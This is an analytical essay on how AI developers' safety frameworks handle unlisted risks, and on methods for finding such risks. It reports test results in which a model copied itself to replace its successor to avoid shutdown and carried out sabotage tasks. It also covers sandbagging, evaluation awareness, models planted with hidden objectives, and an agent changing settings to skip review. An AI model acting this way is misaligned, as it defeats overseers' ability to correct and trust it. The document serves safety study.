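An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and an unlisted scenario is usually a failure of the model or the theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, although they understood the physics well enough to have included it. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old is the clearer case of an unknown unknown, because he could not have accounted for radioactivity, which heats the planet from within but which nobody yet knew about.

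A flawed argument doesn't always understate the risk. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a particular disaster at a Brookhaven collider below 2 in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, without allowing for the fact that only survivors can make such arguments. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the episode to show that experts can miss a serious gap. It also shows why the risk if an argument is flawed is the hardest number to choose, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it should be.

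AI developers rarely publish probabilities of catastrophe, so there is often no figure to correct. But Meta's "moderate or lower" is also conditional, since it holds only if the tests measure what Meta thinks they measure. The correction matters most when a developer claims a risk is extremely small. If the developer put the risk at 10%, an extra one in 100,000 would make no practical difference.

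A second argument for safety makes it less likely that all the arguments are wrong, provided it doesn't share the first one's weakness. The Large Hadron Collider analysis combined arguments well. It argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that stable ones probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. It also argued that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

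### Whether evaluation awareness was an unknown unknown

Testers now routinely find models that can tell when they are being tested, which undermines much of the evidence behind a rating like Muse Spark's. Did anyone predict this?

Sandbagging was foreseeable in a general form. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and under observation, then changes its behavior once it is strong enough. A year later, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, so the idea of a product that behaves differently under test was familiar too. On this account, the frameworks were slow to take up an existing prediction, since OpenAI made sandbagging a Research Category in April 2025 and Meta adopted a matching threat scenario a year later.

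However, Bostrom's treacherous turn involves a system with aims to hide. Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested far more often on public benchmarks than on unpublished ones, perhaps because its training data included material about the public ones. A model can recognise a test for that reason without having any aims to hide. Someone who had listed only the treacherous turn as a risk might have looked for hidden plans and missed a model that recognised tests from its training data.

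Whether an event counts as an unknown unknown therefore depends on how finely the assessor divides the list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick point out that every scenario is a category, such as "pipe break", which covers breaks of many sizes. If every new detail made a new scenario, everything would be an unknown unknown until it happened. Nothing would be one if the list included a scenario as broad as "the AI does something bad".

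A more practical test is whether the entry on the list would have led staff to run a check that catches the problem. Evaluation awareness passes this test, because anyone who took the treacherous turn seriously had a reason to compare a model's behaviour in obvious and realistic tests. That comparison catches a model that has memorised a benchmark as well as one that is scheming. I would therefore call evaluation awareness a prediction that frameworks were late to adopt. Before anyone could measure it in a real model, it belonged in the "no accepted measure" row for people who knew the argument, and in the "known to others" row for any framework author who didn't.

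Hindsight makes this verdict easier to reach than it should be. People have predicted so many things about AI that somebody will have predicted almost any failure, and a developer can't test for all of them. So the existence of a prediction isn't enough to show that a developer should have acted on it. Unlike most, this prediction came with a reason to expect the behaviour and a fairly easy way to look for it.

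### Whether an unspecified risk can justify any restriction

One objection to acting on unforeseen risks is that a claim shouldn't be allowed to stop anything if no evidence can count against it. Even if a developer tests for every risk on its list and finds nothing, a critic can still say that the real danger is something nobody has thought of. The critic could say the same about a new spreadsheet program.

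Kaplan and Garrick accept part of this. They replied to the critic of nuclear power that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness by itself can't favour one option over another. The same is true of holding back an AI model, which may leave people relying on a worse one.

But the options are rarely equal in this respect. A chatbot that millions of people have used for a year has had many more chances to surprise its developer than a new agent with access to a company's network. Ord and colleagues dismiss the fear that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world because there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. With a highly capable agent, there is at least the outline of a mechanism, because it can act on its own and might resist people's attempts to stop it.

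A developer can also use its record of past surprises to estimate how often future incidents will be unforeseen. Knight had doubts about grouping unique decisions, but he noticed that people can group one person's decisions to see how often that person is right. A developer could similarly check whether each serious incident matched a scenario that was on its list *at the time*. If 4 of 20 incidents matched nothing, it might expect about one in five future incidents to match nothing either. Later incidents could prove this estimate wrong. If the share fell to one in fifty, the case for extra caution would weaken.

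The base rate covers only incidents that somebody noticed, and small surprises may be a poor guide to large ones. It also gives the chance that the list is missing a risk, but not how much harm that risk would cause. A sceptic could fairly reply that the hardest number to estimate in the formula is still a guess.

I think a better reply is that an unlisted risk can justify safeguards that work against many causes at once, as defence in depth does in a nuclear plant. It can't justify a ban on one particular kind of training, because that would require an account of what the training would cause. Being able to shut a model down quickly, for example, helps whether the trouble comes from a misaligned goal, a software bug or a stolen password. Staff can also test this safeguard, even though they can't test the risk, by shutting the model down on an ordinary day and timing it.

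Somebody can always propose another layer of protection, so Ord and colleagues suggest a stopping point: the chance of a flaw times the risk given a flaw should be small enough for the stakes. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the product had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw had to be under 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified so low a figure, and they wanted more analysis before the collider ran. CERN went ahead and nothing terrible has happened, but we would expect that whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

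No safeguard works against every cause of loss of control. A shutdown procedure, for example, is useful only if somebody notices a problem while the model is still running on machines the developer controls.

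## What developers say their threat models leave out

Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all acknowledge in their own documents that their threat models are incomplete, but these admissions differ greatly in their effects. Meta's remark about "unknown unknowns" doesn't change what its staff do, while a Google DeepMind rule about what testers can't exclude can lead to new safeguards. The developers don't classify their admissions by effect, but doing so is useful because equally humble statements can have very different consequences.

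### Admissions without consequences

Of the developers, Meta admits most plainly that its threat model may be incomplete. In a footnote to its framework, it writes that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios", that "unknown unknowns" are always possible, and that it does its best. No test, threshold or deadline in the framework depends on this footnote.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, based on an analysis of "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. The thresholds therefore don't cover minor paths or paths that nobody foresaw, though Google DeepMind doesn't point this out.

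OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers only foreseeable risks, but it includes a good practice. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. Staff then know in advance what should make them reopen the decision, at least for conditions that someone foresaw.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says in a footnote that staff looked for spontaneous sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities and did not find enough evidence of it. But it acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could "calibrate its outputs to make the overall evaluation appear credible". A model hiding a skill could pass the easy questions, fail the hard ones at a believable rate, and do slightly worse under pressure, as an honest model might. More tests of the same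 kind wouldn't expose it, because it would calibrate those answers too.

This seems very unlikely for Muse Spark, which often abandoned its main task as soon as it had finished a hidden one. A sceptic could reply that a model calibrating its behaviour would have reason to look clumsy. More behavioural tests won't settle the argument, but other evidence might, such as a study of the computations inside the model. Meta calls the problem an inherent limitation of such assessments and has not changed the rating.

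### Gaps with a name

Meta also lists "emerging" outcomes, which it thinks could be catastrophic but for which it considers the tests too immature to set thresholds.

- Radiological and nuclear weapons: Meta considers access to materials a stronger barrier than access to expert knowledge.
- Physical autonomy: AI that operates drones, power grids or water treatment plants could cause harm on its own or because attackers exploit it. Meta suggests a first test in simulation, such as flying a drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. It might rule out a model that couldn't do this.
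- Loss of human oversight capacity: people can't effectively understand, review or override an AI system's decisions, because their organisation has come to depend on it or their own skills have wasted away. The benefits office described earlier is an example.
- Loss of containment: a model copies its weights out through a security hole, or acquires money or computing power to pursue its objectives.

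This list is more useful than the footnote about unknown unknowns because researchers can use it to decide which tests to build. But once a developer puts an outcome on the list, a bad result for that outcome doesn't count against a model.

In one test, Apollo Research gave Muse Spark a goal, and the model then read messages from a simulated company showing that this goal conflicted with the company's priorities. The company planned to shut the model down and replace it with a successor, which was already running on a server the model could reach. When testers strongly prompted Muse Spark to achieve its goal, it often copied itself to that server and replaced the successor. In another test, Apollo told the model to sabotage simulated AI research, with no monitoring in place. It completed several short sabotage tasks that involved retraining another model to behave maliciously.

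Meta published both results but did not use them for the loss of control rating because it considered the methods not robust enough. As with Apollo's other tests, the scenarios were too artificial to serve as forecasts. But Meta's framework describes containment as fundamental to people's ability to intervene. Meta could have used the results to trigger a closer test, as a capability checkpoint does, without using them to determine the rating.

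Meta also left a gap in its biological assessment. It believes that Muse Spark may pose a risk of helping highly skilled groups develop novel biological weapons, but it postponed the full assessment until a future deployment triggers it. At launch, the model was available only in Meta's own products, with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. This approach is better than promising further research, because it is easier to hold a developer to a postponement with a trigger.

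The report also lists a large gap in the monitoring tests as a limitation. Testers told Muse Spark which hidden task to pursue, but Meta is worried about a model that picks up a harmful goal during training, without anyone's instruction. Meta calls its set-up "materially removed" from that danger. The tests show whether the model can hide an aim, but provide much less evidence about whether it will acquire one. Meta also accepts that a model could misbehave too rarely for its monitors to notice, although it cites research suggesting that current models would reveal this misbehavior in their written reasoning.

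OpenAI identifies gaps in its threat models through its Research Categories and its exploratory tiers for loss of control. Google DeepMind also describes its level for harmful manipulation as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

One of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports assesses eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage, from quietly underperforming on safety research to interfering with decisions in major governments. It then adds a ninth heading, "Other pathways". This is the closest any of these developers comes to the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Such a row is only as useful as the evidence that whatever belongs in it is unlikely, so including the heading does little by itself.

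Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of the alignment risks of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it amended two sections to say that they concerned failure modes similar to those it had already found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". It also clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have mistaken claims about known problems for claims about all problems, and been more confident than the evidence supported.

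### Admissions that change a decision

One clause in Meta's framework is meant to cover risks that aren't on its list. A model can meet the critical threshold if it introduces novel catastrophic risks that Meta can't characterise or bound with current methods. Meta would then continue development only if its "risk assessments are complete" and safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta can't complete an assessment of a risk it can't characterise, so it would probably have to pause development until it understood the risk better.

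These consequences are severe, but the clause is hard to trigger. It appears in the explanatory text, not in the table of thresholds, and applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a strict reading, a novel risk matters only if the model also uniquely enables a scenario already on Meta's list. Meta probably intended a looser reading, in which the novel risk itself counts as a scenario, but doesn't say so.

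The order of the steps is a bigger obstacle. If a model meets no loss of control checkpoint, Meta immediately rates it "moderate or lower", and this stage has no step for asking whether the model poses a risk the checkpoints don't cover. Staff could still raise a new risk through threat modelling, which Meta also does when a model has new capabilities. Adding that question at the checkpoint stage would be an easy improvement.

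Google DeepMind's rule is easier to trigger but narrower. In April 2026 the company introduced tracked capability levels, set below its critical ones, to help it spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). One of these levels concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and if it finds that risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The rule does not apply to further development.

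Under this rule, uncertainty about a model counts against it. OpenAI does something similar when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out. But both companies' rules are about capabilities they already track, so staff can use them to decide what to do when a measurement is unclear, but not to deal with a scenario that nobody has thought to measure.

Anthropic has changed a risk rating because of something it had overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the filters on platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it admitted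 that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, and few developers make it publicly. Finding one gap that a threat model should have covered is evidence that the model may have others. The platforms were not strictly an unknown unknown, though, because Anthropic's own staff ran them, and someone going through the company's systems one by one could have listed them.

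### Who has to look for new risks

When developers admit that their threat models are incomplete, the admission is more convincing if someone is responsible for narrowing the gaps. This table shows what Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise in their frameworks, and what Anthropic has done in practice.

| Developer | Who looks | How often | What happens when they find a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
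| Meta | Internal and external experts in workshops; the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessment and for updating the framework | "Periodic" exercises, and when new capabilities may pose novel risks; framework update at least every 12 months | Staff design new tests, and add the risk to the framework if it meets the four entry criteria |
| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | No named person for the search; seven officials or groups may propose updates to the framework | Framework assessment at least every 12 months | The legal department decides which updates are necessary; board-level bodies oversee material ones |
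| Google DeepMind | No named person or team | Continuing research; framework review at least once a year | It updates its risk domains and levels "where necessary", and governance bodies review the new version |
| Anthropic (practice) | Internal and outside reviewers have examined its risk reports | Risk reports in February and August 2026 | It revised its threat models after a 2025 pilot, and corrected its February rating in August |

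Meta gives the clearest account of how it searches for new risks, which includes drawing on user feedback. For some risks, the search has to involve government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge. Meta calls the search "periodic", which could mean every month or every two years. The people who must confirm an updated framework also assign risk levels to models and approve their release, so recognising a new risk can add to their own work.

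OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying risks, but it describes their inputs in more detail than their steps. Its rules for changing the framework are more precise. The people who may propose a change include the heads of preparedness and safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days. These rules specify who can propose adding a risk once someone has found it, but they don't require anyone to look for new ones.

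Google DeepMind says it continues to assess whether there are other domains of severe risk. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph that calls responsibilities "clearly defined" without saying whose they are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the April version, calls that section thin, which is fair. The company has published four versions since May 2024, according to the same commentary, so it has revised the framework every seven to nine months, more often than it promised.

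A year is a long time between reviews in this field. Meta's Muse Spark was a chat assistant in April 2026, and by September Meta had launched a consumer agent. Meta promises to update a model's report when the model gets new powers. Both Meta and Google DeepMind will also review their frameworks early if they have reason to think them inadequate, but this depends on somebody noticing the reason. Even Anthropic's reports, which have been about six months apart, are slightly out of date when they appear. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July.

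None of the three frameworks sets a deadline for testing a newly found risk. They are also vague about models already in use, although a new risk is most urgent in models that millions of people are using. Meta says it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after it revises its framework, but does not commit to doing so.

Meta also ran an open-ended study of Muse Spark's behaviour, including personality questionnaires and unconstrained conversations, to find "unknown unknowns that targeted evaluations might miss". Meta's framework doesn't mention this kind of study, so it is unclear how a strange result would reach the people who write threat models.

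### Whether the admissions are candour or cover

On a generous reading, these admissions are ordinary scientific honesty. Researchers list the limitations of their work so that others can find flaws in it, and a developer that hid them would be harder to correct. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report supports this reading. An internal team and METR both reviewed it, using evidence beyond what the company published. Both agreed with its assessment of the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic says the exercise led it to "substantially revise" its threat models.

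METR was harsher about one part of a later report, Anthropic's from February 2026. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable. METR (2026) examined that argument with access to non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR kept that conclusion in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. This did not mean that the risk was high, since it could be very low even if Anthropic's argument was inadequate.

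By August, Anthropic was "less confident" than in earlier reports, according to its assessment of an unreleased model, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company's most concrete tests no longer detected increases in what its models could do.

A less generous reading is that Meta's footnote about unknown unknowns is a disclaimer. It would be true of both Meta's most dangerous model and a harmless one, so it can't help anyone decide which to release. Meta gives up nothing by including it, and could point to it as a warning after an accident. Google DeepMind's definition has a similar effect. If a model caused harm in a way nobody had foreseen, the company could correctly say that its thresholds had worked as designed.

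The two readings fit different admissions. The disclaimer reading fits Meta's general footnote well but Anthropic's correction poorly, because Anthropic publicly changed a rating it could have left alone. Meta's publication of the self-copying results falls in between. It gave critics useful evidence against the model, but Meta had already decided that the evidence wouldn't affect the rating.

Even the good examples have limits. METR needed confidential material to judge Anthropic's argument, so a published admission isn't enough for outsiders to find the gaps. METR was also reviewing the argument about a risk that Anthropic had already listed. Such a review can show that a developer has underestimated a known risk, but a favourable verdict wouldn't mean the list was complete. Anthropic acknowledged the problem with its contractor platforms only after discovering it, and a general statement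 in February that some risks might be missing would not have led anyone to look there.

Critics should be careful how they use developers' admissions of gaps in their threat models, because developers will write fewer of them if each one is used to accuse them. It would be more productive to ask what developers will do about the gaps. For each emerging outcome, Meta could name the event that would oblige it to start a full assessment, as it did for novel biological weapons. For containment, an obvious choice would be a model copying itself in any test.

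### Whether "moderate or lower" fits with an admitted gap

Meta's rating and its admissions are consistent if the rating covers only the scenarios on Meta's list. Meta supports this interpretation by calling a "moderate or lower" model safe to deploy widely without specific safeguards for "the threat scenarios and outcomes outlined here". For loss of control, those are the four scenarios about evaluation and monitoring.

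Meta summarizes its finding for Muse Spark as "We assess loss of control risk as 'moderate or lower'" and explains the scope of that rating in the next sentence. The summary tends to be repeated without that explanation, and a reader who sees it alone will think the rating covers every way of losing control. Taken that broadly, the rating does conflict with Meta's admissions, because Meta can't have rated the parts of the risk that it says it can't yet assess.

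The footnote about calibrated answers is a harder case because the gap it describes falls within the rating's scope. One of the four scenarios is that a model's behaviour in tests fails to predict its behaviour in use. Meta rates Muse Spark as unable to contribute substantially to this scenario, though it concedes in the footnote that behavioural tests can't rule out a model that deliberately makes its results look credible. In an enhanced evaluation, Meta would count such doubt against the model if testers couldn't rule out evasion with "reasonable confidence", but the doubt in the footnote has no such effect.

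Meta can answer that reasonable confidence does not require certainty, and that a model with Muse Spark's weaknesses is very unlikely to be capable of such deception. That judgement is defensible, but the evidence for those weaknesses comes from the same kind of test. Muse Spark also seems to have met the checkpoint for selective performance, which should have led to the stricter evaluation. Meta's case would be stronger if it had applied the stricter rule and explained why the model passed.

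Google DeepMind draws the broader conclusion from its own list that a model reaching none of its levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the risk scenarios. This reasoning holds for unforeseen paths only if they require at least as much capability as the foreseen ones, and there is no general reason to expect that. For example, a model can recognise a memorised test without any strategic reasoning.

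A developer could avoid much of this trouble by including scope and level of confidence in the rating. Muse Spark's might read "moderate or lower for evaluation and monitoring; containment and oversight capacity not rated". Anthropic already does this in part. Its August report rated automated research "low", but according to rud.is, the company was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models. Anyone deciding how closely to watch a model would want to know whether "low" means the tests found little or have stopped working.

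## Methods for finding risks nobody has listed

Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise to look for new risks, but they publish little about how well their searches work. They can choose from at least five methods: expert workshops, open-ended red teaming, systems-theoretic hazard analysis, blind audits and monitoring of real use. Some mainly collect what people already suspect, but others can reveal a problem nobody had in mind, as long as somebody recognises it as a problem.

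### Expert workshops and threat maps

One way to find unlisted risks is to hold a workshop. The organiser asks people with different expertise how an AI system could cause a disaster, then sorts their answers into a list or map that testers can use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used this method. Between April and October 2025, their institute held four closed-door discussions with people from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. It also interviewed researchers and ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

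Workshops are good at finding risks that other people already know about. Participants can also identify a risk together that none of them had seen alone. For example, a security specialist might explain how intruders move through a network, and a machine learning engineer might realise that an AI agent already has the access an intruder would need. But a workshop won't find a risk if no participant has any part of the idea.

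Threat mapping builds on the results by drawing the routes from a starting point to a disaster. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) starts from AI companies' growing use of AI systems to do their own research. A misaligned system might pass its misalignment on to the more capable system it helps build, and the company might then lose control of that successor. Apollo collected routes like this from published scenarios and its own staff's expertise, and presents them in a compact map and a detailed one.

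The map applies only under three conditions: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. Apollo also includes only routes in which the AI system acts without human involvement. These limits keep the map manageable but exclude a lot. A malfunctioning system isn't scheming, so the map leaves out pure malfunctions, although Apollo's own researchers had argued a few months earlier that one could cause a loss of control. The map also leaves out cases in which a system persuades an engineer to do the work for it.

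Apollo invites readers to send in mechanisms missing from its map. One of the main advantages of a map is that an outsider can spot a gap in it more easily than in fifty pages of prose. There is little evidence about how much such maps leave out.

### Open-ended red teaming

Red teamers usually look for harms on a list, but in open-ended red teaming they can explore beyond it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed that every developer should do this, using both its own staff and outsiders. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

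Under this procedure, the developer first collects known risks from published research. It may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must justify the exclusion in writing. It then models how each remaining risk could lead to harm. A red team with enough expertise, time and access uses a systematic method to search the model for anything this work missed. Promising findings go through several increasingly thorough rounds of triage. In an early round, staff might draw a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into branches. If a finding proves serious, the developer revises its account of the risk and assesses the model again. Campos and colleagues also want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings.

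Their example concerns biological weapons. A developer might judge this risk by what a model learned in training. If the model can also read very long documents, a user can supply the knowledge it lacks, and the developer would need to change its risk assessment. Biological weapons were already on the list, and only the way a model could contribute to them was new. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, this is refinement, which is easier than discovering a wholly new kind of harm.

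Red teamers work with the model itself, so they can come across behaviour that no workshop participant would have suggested. They are likely to miss behaviour that is rare, that takes weeks of use to develop, or that appears only with tools and access they don't have. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can do most risk management before it finishes training a model. Open-ended red teaming, however, needs a model to test, so it happens close to the planned release date, when a surprising result is least welcome.

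Campos and colleagues give no success rate, but Anthropic has measured one for an automated version. Its 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, without being told which behaviour to look for. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models, though a person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. It also found behaviour that nobody had planted, including Claude's "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This isn't a catastrophic risk, but it is one of the clearer cases of an open-ended search finding something that almost nobody would have listed.

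In March 2026, Anthropic introduced abstractive red-teaming, a method that searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character. Someone has to describe the intended character first, but they don't have to predict how the model will depart from it, which is much harder.

### Systems-theoretic hazard analysis

Engineers often analyse an accident by looking for the part that broke. In a fault tree, for example, they start with the accident and work backwards to the component failures that could have caused it. This approach can miss accidents in which every part did its job and the danger came from how the parts interacted. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control instead. It has four steps, which Barrett and colleagues describe in their December 2025 paper:

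1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody takes the action when it is needed, somebody takes it when it isn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
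4. Work out what could make each of these happen.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The following simplified example is based on theirs.

An AI agent writes and changes a company's code. After each working session, an AI monitor reads the record and raises an alert if something looks wrong. A human supervisor reads the alerts and can stop the agent. The loss to avoid is the company losing control of its own code, and the hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the agent can do. The control action to examine is the supervisor's stop command.

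| How the stop command could be unsafe | What could cause it | What the company could require |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor doesn't give it when it is needed | The monitor doesn't cover sessions on an engineer's own set-up, so there is no alert | No agent runs outside the monitored set-up |
| The supervisor gives it when it isn't needed | A false alarm stops the agent halfway through a repair to the access controls, leaving them open | The agent makes such changes all at once or not at all |
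| The supervisor gives it too late | The monitor reads the session only after it ends | The monitor reads risky actions before they take effect |
| The stop doesn't last long enough | A colleague restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause | Only the person investigating can lift the stop |

Carlucci and colleagues emphasise the third row. Suppose the agent works for two hours and, ten minutes in, changes a setting so that its later changes skip human review. Public descriptions of such monitoring suggest that a person looks at an alert about 30 minutes after a session ends, so the supervisor learns of the change at about minute 150. The monitor correctly identifies the problem, the supervisor responds at once, and the stop command works. A search for broken parts would find none, even though the company's code has been open to unreviewed changes for about 140 minutes.

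Nobody had to know why the agent changed the setting. Checking risky actions before they take effect also protects against many causes, including ones nobody has thought of. STPA is unusually well suited to unforeseen risks because it can lead an analyst to such safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues supplemented STPA with two related methods. They used one to find ways ordinary work can weaken good safeguards over time. For instance, permission exceptions can accumulate, or a company can replace the agent's model overnight but keep monitors tuned to the old one. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code and check whether the code fits the explanation rather than whether it is safe. The researchers used the other method to find gaps in published rules. They found a named official who could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but none with the matching power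 to restrict its use.

The first two steps of STPA still depend on imagination, because an analyst has to name the losses and draw the controls. The purchasing agent described earlier kept ordering stock through a second process that its operators didn't know about. An analyst who left that process out of the diagram would have concluded that the stop command worked. Barrett and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis method can guarantee a complete result. They also limited their study to a simple arrangement in which people control a system containing one AI, and left out interactions between several agents.

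Barrett and colleagues report that, in non-AI industries, STPA has revealed hazards that less structured methods missed. They also cite a 2025 application to an AI system with a similar result. These results show that STPA finds additional hazards, but not what share of all hazards it finds. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the hazards they found occur in practice, and they expect that other analysts would draw the system differently. They also didn't rank the hazards, because the data for estimating likelihoods aren't public. A company that used STPA would need to decide which hazards on a long list to fix first.

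### Blind audits with planted flaws

A search for unknown risks is hard to score because nobody knows how many there were to find. A blind audit avoids this problem. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can count the successes.

Anthropic ran an influential exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to support a reliable success rate. The organisers also couldn't repeat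 the exercise with the same auditors, because the auditors already knew the answer.

Researchers can run automated auditors on the same exercise as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with tools for examining the model's training data and internal computations solved the 2025 exercise in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess. When researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the attempts had failed independently, four would have been enough for about a 43% chance of at least one correct answer. The investigators therefore probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to recognise a correct answer.

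Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated audits on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, using four training methods for each, which gave 56 models. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Most of the models rarely revealed their planted behaviour when asked. An AI investigator that wasn't given the list of behaviours questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

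The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which sometimes revealed what the target had learned. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then had the more effective training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. No tool helped much, and most made the investigator slightly worse.

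A list of expected problems can narrow a search, as happened with one of the tools, Anthropic's automated auditing program Petri. Petri turns short instructions into test conversations, and its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator could read Petri's results, it succeeded more often at finding the models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but less often at finding the models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Investigators that read the summaries of Petri's results asked the target about a third as many questions of their own. Half of them also asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without it almost never raised.

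The investigator also missed flaws when it had evidence of them. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator classified this as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis to check. People have the same difficulty with unlisted risks.

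Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two that had no such training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, while the agent's own reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

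The agent had also found clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic. It lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained lesser misbehaviour. The researcher recovered it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. One of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behavior". A category for anything strange is useful in a search for unforeseen risks because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

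These saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which made the audit easy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from the UK's AI Security Institute, where auditors had to say which of five models were concealing their abilities. They classified one of the five correctly. After they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Auditors can therefore fail even when they know what kind of flaw to look for.

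These figures don't measure how often auditors would detect unforeseen risks, because researchers imagined every planted flaw and the auditors knew there might be something to find. Planted flaws may also be easier to detect than natural ones, since the narrow training used to plant them can leave recognisable traces in a model. But researchers often train these models to resist questioning, which may make them harder to audit than a model with an accidental flaw. These audits are most useful for comparing tools and showing where a search fails.

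### Monitoring, incident reports and warning levels

All the methods so far can miss problems that appear only in real use, so developers also monitor models after deployment. In the system Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, an AI monitor reads an agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use, and flags anything concerning. A filter removes most of the flags and summarises the rest. A small team then reads a few dozen cases a week and passes serious ones on for investigation.

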